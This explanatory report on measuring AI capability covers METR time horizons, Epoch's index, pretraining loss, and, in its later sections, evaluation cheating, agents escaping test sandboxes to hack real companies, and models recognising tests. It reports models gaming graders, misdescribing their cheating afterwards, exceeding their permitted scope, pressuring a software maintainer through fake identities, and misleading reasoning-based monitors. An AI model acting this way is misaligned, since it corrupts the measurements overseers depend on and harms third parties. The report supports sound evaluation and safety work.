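In May 2026 METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The estimates had been becoming less reliable before that. In March, METR (2026) tested how much its estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, then about 12 hours, depended on the choice of curve. In one check, it altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's results but lowered its estimated horizon to 9 hours. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%. There were hardly any tasks near the length where the curve crosses 50%, so failures on ten-minute tasks had a large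 effect on the estimate.

A few tasks could move the result just as much. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the machine learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. *How to game the METR plot* made a similar complaint about the earlier, smaller suite, which had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time. METR also has to decide how to count runs in which a model cheats, which led to conflicting horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

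Changing the suite can also change the apparent speed of progress. When METR enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

In July, METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an agent at improving something. It addresses two faults of the time horizon, which ignores partial success and doesn't specify how much an agent may spend. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR reran their final programs. GPT-5.5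 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements, though their value was small compared with what people had already spent on the problem.

On 20 November, METR published a new version of the time horizon that added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

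The new suite will probably run out of long enough tasks too. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, from about 40 hours to 400. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for NanoGPT contributors, one person's attempt at a 400-hour task would cost $60,000 and take ten weeks. Even in the old suite, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

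### Whose hours, which tasks, and why 50%

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR bases its human times on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes the people in the sample as skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience, mostly from leading universities. It accepts that its times are probably longer than an expert who already knows the project would need, and suggests reading a "two-hour task" as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

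An error of this kind affects the number of hours more than the trend. If every human time were twice its true value, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time wouldn't change. Random error is more harmful because the longest listed task times are then likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR estimates that 80% of single human times fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of its own guesses within a factor of four. When METR tried to correct for the inflation, its results suggested cutting these horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

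The narrow range of tasks is the more serious problem. The old suite consisted mainly of self-contained software tasks that a program could score. Drawing on METR's own paper, Witkin lists ways these tasks differ from real work: they involve no other agents, few limits on resources, and little punishment for mistakes. METR replies that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

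Data from inside AI companies now give some idea of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks estimated to need two to four hours of human work, and 35% of those needing four to eight. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at a little over two hours, compared with about a working week on METR's new suite. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents and the task lengths are estimates, but only a very large error would close the gap. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is also widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Some of that slower growth could be because staff gave the agents harder tasks as the agents improved.

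In its November update, METR tested models on some work that no program can score. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to work of this kind.

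Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the 50% mark is a low bar that leaves out reliability, and points out that METR's old tasks still had plenty of headroom at 80% or 95%. METR answers that horizons at 50% and 80% have grown similarly, and that measuring one at 99% would take many more very short tasks. In the worked example, the 99% horizon is 36 seconds. If one short task in a hundred were faulty, even a perfect model would struggle to reach 99%.

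The 50% horizon is a reasonable choice for tracking progress because it depends less on the shape of the fitted curve than the 80% horizon does. In METR's March analysis, plausible alternative curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% but raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Marcus's objection still holds for anyone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised, since Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours at 50% but only a little over one hour at 80%.

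### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, works without human times. Epoch AI builds it from scores on 41 benchmarks, using a form of item response theory that treats each benchmark as a single item. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives each model one number for capability (C) and each benchmark two, a difficulty (D) and a slope (α):

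expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The fitting procedure estimates the difficulties, along with the other parameters, from the scores of models that have taken several of the same benchmarks. Two models can therefore get comparable capability estimates without sharing a benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the ones they took.

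The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI anchors it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score so far, 174, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. A week later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable.

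How much a point is worth depends on the benchmark. WeirdML, which sets unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. The formula gives these expected scores:

| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

Going from 140 to 150 on Epoch AI's index adds 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML. Going from 169 to 174 adds almost nothing on ARC-AGI, so the evidence for Fable's lead over GPT-6 Astra has to come mainly from harder benchmarks. Epoch AI only includes a model if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, so the index also needs a steady supply of harder tests.

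Differences in points may be easier to understand as time. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a five-point lead would equal roughly four months of progress. Smaller leads may only reflect uncertainty in the scores. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of 154 for Gemini 3 Pro had an interval of 151.5 to 158.4.

The index has no maximum, and its unit has no meaning outside the index. A score of 174 therefore doesn't make a model 16% more capable than one at 150, just as 30°C isn't twice as hot as 15°C. For the same reason, a steady gain of 14 points a year doesn't prove that ability itself grows steadily. The score also doesn't show what a model is good at. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field, so a low ECI can't rule out, say, a dangerous skill in biology.

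Voudouris and colleagues' complaint about measurements that depend on other systems applies to Epoch AI's index, which estimates difficulty from the models' own results. METR's task lengths don't have this problem. Both scales show that progress sped up in 2024, but Epoch AI puts the acceleration at 90% on its own index and 40% on METR's.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

A profile gives separate scores for abilities that a single index combines. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rate each test item on 18 scales, such as the logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science it demands. The language model follows written rubrics with levels from 0 to 5. The evaluator then plots a tested model's success rate against the level of demand on each scale and finds the level at which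 the tested model succeeds half the time. The calculation resembles METR's but uses 18 measures of difficulty instead of one.

Suppose one model reaches 4.5 on reasoning and 2.5 on science, and another reaches the reverse. They might get the same ECI, but a buyer whose task needs level 4 reasoning and level 2 science should pick the first. The buyer can also use each model's profile to predict how it will do on a task that neither model has seen, and then check the prediction.

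A profile depends on someone choosing the right demands, as does the approach Voudouris and colleagues propose. The ratings could also be as weakly related to models' results as GPQA's difficulty labels were. A profile is also a poor basis for a rule that needs one number.

### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that requires no tasks. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it conveys the same information.

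OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on company code kept out of the training data. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki argues that loss stays informative as benchmarks fall out of use, and expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He doesn't know what the new abilities will be. This is a serious gap in a measure of capability, because evaluators can use the scale to anticipate new abilities but not to decide what to test for.

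Perplexity scores would also be hard to compare across companies. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a score depends on the test text and on how each model splits text into tokens. Microsoft's AI chief also objected that different labs' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Labs could partly solve this by measuring loss per character on a shared text, but they would need a text that none of them had trained on.

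Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to it as the basis for a limit. Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. AECI uses mostly private benchmarks, so, as the reference page *Epoch AI* notes, its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures:

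| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the loss figure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores.

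Pachocki had already conceded that loss misses advances made after pretraining, and he never proposed using it alone. Which measures should supplement it remains an open question. Kaplan suggests benchmarks such as the ECI, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, and resident outside auditors. His figures are a strong case against any limit based on loss alone, but a weaker one against using loss as one trigger among several, because a developer can track loss during pretraining. By contrast, o3 would have triggered an ECI limit only after OpenAI had built it.

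## Models that cheat, and tests that escape their setting

METR and Epoch AI build their scales from tasks that models passed or failed, and both assume that a model passed by doing the work the evaluator intended. By 2026 this was often a bad assumption. An agent with a command line and an internet connection can sometimes look up the answer, or satisfy the grader without solving the problem. In a few tests, agents have also broken into real companies' computers while trying to finish the task.

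### What counts as cheating

In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old test transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". It distinguishes solution contamination, in which the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which the model finds a way to score well without fulfilling the task's purpose.

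If the agent repairing the calendar program found the maintainers' later repair and copied it, that would be solution contamination, whereas switching off the check that exposed the bug would be grader gaming. Solution contamination happens during the test, so unlike contamination of training data, it can affect an item written after the model finished training.

This definition depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. NIST's *Background* explains that an unintended solution spoils the measurement whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. Such solutions also put models that respect the spirit of the instructions at a disadvantage. AISI's definition is closer to a judgement of conduct because it requires an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, so the two bodies' figures aren't directly comparable.

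CAISI counted the runs in which cheating produced a successful solution:

| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known software flaws), internal version | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because people confirmed every case but the search tool may have missed others. The averages also hide differences between models. CAISI traced all five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified to one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and the gaming raised its score on the benchmark's 498 tasks by one percentage point. On CVE-Bench, several models, including the much older GPT-4o, found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so a high rate can reflect flaws in the test as much as the model's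 behavior.

### Attempts, successes and cheating that nobody catches

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study from July 2026, counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they work. In these tests a model has to find a hidden piece of text in a simulated network by breaking in, within stated limits. A language model read each transcript and flagged any step outside those limits. AISI refined this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cases of cheating that people had found by hand. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs for each of the five models, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

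| Model | Runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. With 475 runs, each rate has a margin of error of about 3 points. The order of each company's models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates probably isn't.

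AISI saw no clear trend between capability and cheating, and thinks the details of training matter more. But five strong models from two companies are too few to rule out a trend. NIST cites an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more.

When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some called a prohibited action acceptable, which AISI says may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning wasn't a dependable guide either, and how much such reasoning reveals evidently varies a lot with the model and the test. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason in writing, and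 that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40% of cases. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a benchmark on which 72% of cheating episodes came with an explicit rationale.

Models try to cheat more often than cheating inflates their scores, because an attempt has to fool the grader and then get past whoever reviews the run. Most attempts don't fool the grader. On Cybench, CAISI found that every model tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle, and none succeeded. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results.

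Nobody can count undetected cheating directly, but evaluators can estimate how much it might affect scores. The monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in 12.6% of runs, or about 60. If the monitor catches 90% of attempts, it missed about seven. If a quarter of those seven were wrongly graded as successes, they would add 0.4 percentage points to the model's success rate, and if all of them were, 1.4 points. The 90% is the weak part of this calculation because it is invented. AISI estimated its monitor's real miss rate from examples that people had already recognised as cheating, so those examples would not include cheating too subtle for people to notice.

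### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or 270

An extra point hardly matters on an ordinary benchmark. It can matter enormously if the false passes fall on the few tasks that determine the result, as happened when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR detected more cheating than it had from any public model tested in the same scaffold. In one task the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon depended on what METR did with such runs:

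| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At METR's earlier doubling time of 131 days, that is some 20 months of progress.

Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Each figure rests on a guess about how the four cheating runs would have gone without the loophole. The 30% figure assumes the model would have failed all four, the 50% figure assumes it would have done as well as in its honest runs,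 and the 70% figure assumes it would have succeeded in all four. If models cheat mostly when they are stuck, 50% is too high.

METR considered none of its three estimates robust. Its standard method is to count cheating as failure, but so many runs were in question that the result depended heavily on which ones METR detected and how it classified them. Dropping the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting them as successes put the estimate far beyond the longest tasks in the suite. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions may have affected how often the model cheated.

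METR fell back on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. That judgement was sensible but less secure than a measurement, since a model that cheats on one set of tasks may well have cheated on others. Counting cheating as failure is fair for comparing models, but it can underestimate a dangerous ability. Evaluators worried about that would do better to close the loopholes and run the affected tasks again, if the release date allows it.

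METR found some reassurance in how openly the model cheated, because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also have caught something worse. METR said it could become more concerned about a future model that cheated much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

### Comparing models by how often they cheat

Some newer tests measure a model's propensity to cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines hard assignments in mathematics, coding, office work and other fields with opportunities to cheat, so researchers can see what an agent does when honest work is difficult.

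In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of AI models based on 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, and that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

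The difference between 1% and 60% is too large to be noise, and a buyer should take it seriously. Small differences near the top mean less, because 25 scenarios can cover only some of the ways to cheat. A model whose training included similar loopholes may have a low rate here and a higher one elsewhere. METR's warning also applies, since a rate of 0.8% could come from a model that rarely cheats or from one that cheats in ways Gray Swan doesn't look for.

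These percentages also don't carry over to everyday work, where chances to cheat may be rarer or harder to spot. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports OpenAI's own estimate that in about one in 400 coding tasks from its staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. That category is broader than cheating, yet the rate is far below the 12.6% in AISI's tests. Gray Swan still thinks developers should aim for very nearly zero, arguing in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that agents get chances to cheat many times a day, so even a low rate adds up.

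### Defences and their limits

The easiest defence is to state the rules clearly. CAISI admits in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that some of its own instructions were at fault. It had never told models not to look up walkthroughs for Cybench. Its instructions for CVE-Bench were too strict and banned all additional information about a flaw, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code and study it. The new rules allow that but forbid looking up ready-made attacks. They also reduced false alarms when CAISI reviewed the transcripts, because the reviewers had a clearer standard. But models can still break clear rules. MIRI's survey describes agents that ignored an instruction while referring to it in their reasoning, and AISI saw models consider whether a step would be cheating and then take it.

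Closing a loophole works whether the model would have exploited it deliberately or by accident. SWE-bench Verified restores its test files before scoring, so agents that edited them gained nothing. According to *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the developer of the Laguna coding models found that all four agent benchmarks it used were vulnerable, through leaked project histories or solutions on the web. It removed the leaked histories before running the tests and offered the repairs to the benchmarks' maintainers. The effect on scores can be large. NIST cites a Scale AI study in which blocking one website that hosts many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%.

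However, evaluators can only close the loopholes someone has noticed, and closing some of them also takes away legitimate tools. CAISI's agents used the internet mostly to install software and sometimes to read documentation. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, while its security tests allow software installation and access to a list of approved sites. A model that would have found something useful on other sites will perform worse in these tests than it would for a real attacker.

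The remaining option is to review what the model did. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how it used several language models as reviewers, because there were far too many transcripts for people to read. Each reviewer gets the transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known kinds of cheating on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. It identifies the suspicious messages and rates its confidence that the model cheated from 1 to 10. CAISI averages the ratings and counts 5 or more as a detection, and people then confirm the cases where the cheating succeeded. CAISI deliberately began with reviewers that flagged too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but never see the cases that reviewers miss.

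Language-model reviewers are good at catching obvious cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set programming problems on which cheating was easy and compared several ways of detecting it. A language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection very little. Ambiguous cases are harder, and a reviewer that reads the model's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tried new monitors on the transcripts of its own security incidents, those that relied on the model's reasoning missed the most serious case. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted that claim.

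Evaluators therefore benefit from monitoring that doesn't depend on the model's account, such as a record of network traffic. One AISI test was accidentally impossible to solve, and the agent responded by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which a security alert detected. People outside the organisation can also check a model's behaviour if evaluators share their transcripts. SWE-bench publishes the logs behind its leaderboard, so when users discovered that agents could find later fixes in a code repository's history, others could check which results this had affected.

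### When a test reaches real systems

Evaluators usually test a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off, and the test may also require access to the open internet. Both choices remove a barrier to harmful actions, so preventing harm then depends on the remaining isolation and on someone watching the test.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, the models were trying to get the solution to a benchmark, a form of cheating that CAISI calls solution contamination.

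The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among the 141,006 runs reviewed. A fourth came to light in August. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

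- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
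- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept writing that everything they saw was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. To test this, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it carried on in most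 reruns.

In AISI's incident, also in July, internet access was deliberate, not the result of a misconfigured connection. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one security challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, therefore included unauthorised actions. The actions weren't independent, though, and most were part of one agent's sustained effort.

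In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Some agents also left notes and accounts online that later runs found and used. This also makes the test results unreliable, because the usual margin of error assumes that one run can't help another.

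A mistake in AISI's instructions was part of the cause, because in a number of runs it made the task appear impossible to solve within its scope. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed.

### What evaluators and developers changed

AISI and Anthropic both discovered the problem late. The activity in AISI's tests began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual outgoing traffic. It stopped every run within an hour. The January incident at Anthropic went unnoticed for seven months, and the company's first search missed it because the relevant transcripts weren't in the set it examined. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no other cases as serious. METR (2026) reported in August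 that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

AISI is building monitoring that can block an action during a test. AISI will also require a reason for any internet access and check that each task can be solved by the intended route. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and added a similar real-time block, which ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The default is a sealed environment, which the evaluator verifies before each evaluation. The model under test should first try to escape, under close supervision and with no internet access. The instructions should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because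 the second statement may turn out to be false, and a model that believes it is offline has a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

Checking that tasks are solvable removes only some of the pressure on an agent to go outside the test's limits. Some tasks are deliberately too hard for current models, and an agent stuck on one may not be able to tell it from an impossible task.

Anthropic also traces part of the problem to training, where a model can earn rewards by cheating on a flawed task. To test the effect, it trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulated tests, that model tended to break out of its environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. The experiment supports a link between cheating in training and conduct like that seen in July, but it doesn't show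 how much of that conduct was due to flawed training.

Newer models behave better but still need monitoring. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation where the task could not be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that they were in a simulation. This time they were right, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on a real network.

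## Models that recognise a test or underperform on purpose

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In Anthropic's re-creation of the July incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation. A model may recognise a test, say so in its written reasoning, and behave differently because of it, but one of these can happen without the others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Nayan et al., 2026) found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently.

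### When recognition biases a result

Only a change in behaviour biases the result. Suppose an agent cuts corners in 40% of real coding jobs. It recognises 80% of test jobs as tests, and cuts corners in only 10% of those. The test will report 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%, or 16%. If the agent recognised every test but worked as usual, the test would report the correct 40%. In general,

bias = share of tests recognised × change in behaviour on recognising one.

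Here the bias is 0.8 × −30 = −24 points. It is the same whether or not the agent mentions its suspicion, although evaluators are more likely to notice the problem if the agent does.

The error can go in either direction, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, point out:

| Kind of test | What the model does | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Underperforms on purpose | Too low |
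| Capability | Uses its knowledge of the test to cheat | Too high |
| Propensity | Behaves better than in real use | Too reassuring |
| Propensity | Behaves worse because nothing seems real | Too alarming |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes both good and bad conduct in tests the model had recognised. Researchers used a tool that translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into plain language. In some transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test, didn't mention this, and behaved well. In others it concluded that the setting was fake and that the test was whether it would refuse, then complied anyway. Most of these transcripts came from an early version of the model, and monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

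### How well models can spot a test

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 transcripts of chats and agent tasks from 61 sources, including both evaluations and real use. They then asked nine leading models whether each transcript came from a test.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at telling test transcripts from real ones, had an area under the curve of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This means that, given a random test transcript and a random real one, Gemini had an 83% chance of rating the test transcript as more test-like. Guessing would give 50%. On agent transcripts alone, which contain more clues such as folder names and system settings, the best result was 0.95.

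Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. They kept four of Needham and colleagues' questions and added 16 of their own, such as whether someone was likely to use the output or score it. For each model they then picked the set of up to five that worked best. Results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each closed developer did best:

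| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The 0.89 can't be compared with the human 0.92 because the transcripts were different. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 0.83 on the old set to 0.76 on the new one. The models may also partly be recognising each other's writing. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. The figures in the table aren't corrected for this.

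The answers also depend on which question the model is asked. GPT-5.4 almost never said that the purpose of GDPval's tasks was to measure a model, but when asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually said a test. Both answers are reasonable, because GDPval is a benchmark made of realistic office work.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit, assuming that the models answered honestly. What models say unprompted is a poor substitute, because they can mention being tested less often even as they get better at identifying tests. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which identified tests correctly 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests correctly 72% of the time and mentioned being tested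 in 11% of interactions.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

In a 2026 experiment, researchers added and removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They used four sets of 500 questions, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinion. In some runs, they inserted a sentence about being tested and let the model continue from there. In others, they cut the reasoning off just before such a sentence and regenerated the rest until the model finished without one.

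The effects were small. Inserting the sentence a third of the way through changed almost nothing, though inserting it at the very start moved political answers 11.3 percentage points towards taking no position. Runs in which models raised the possibility of a test themselves differed from the others by at most 3.7 points. The researchers think models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards.

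This is good evidence that a result isn't necessarily biased just because the model says it suspects a test, but weaker evidence that such awareness is harmless. The models rarely gave unsafe answers, so they had little room to improve when they suspected a test. Averages also hid some large shifts, including one of 26 points in a single model's political answers. None of the four question sets measured capability, so the experiment can't show whether awareness leads to underperformance.

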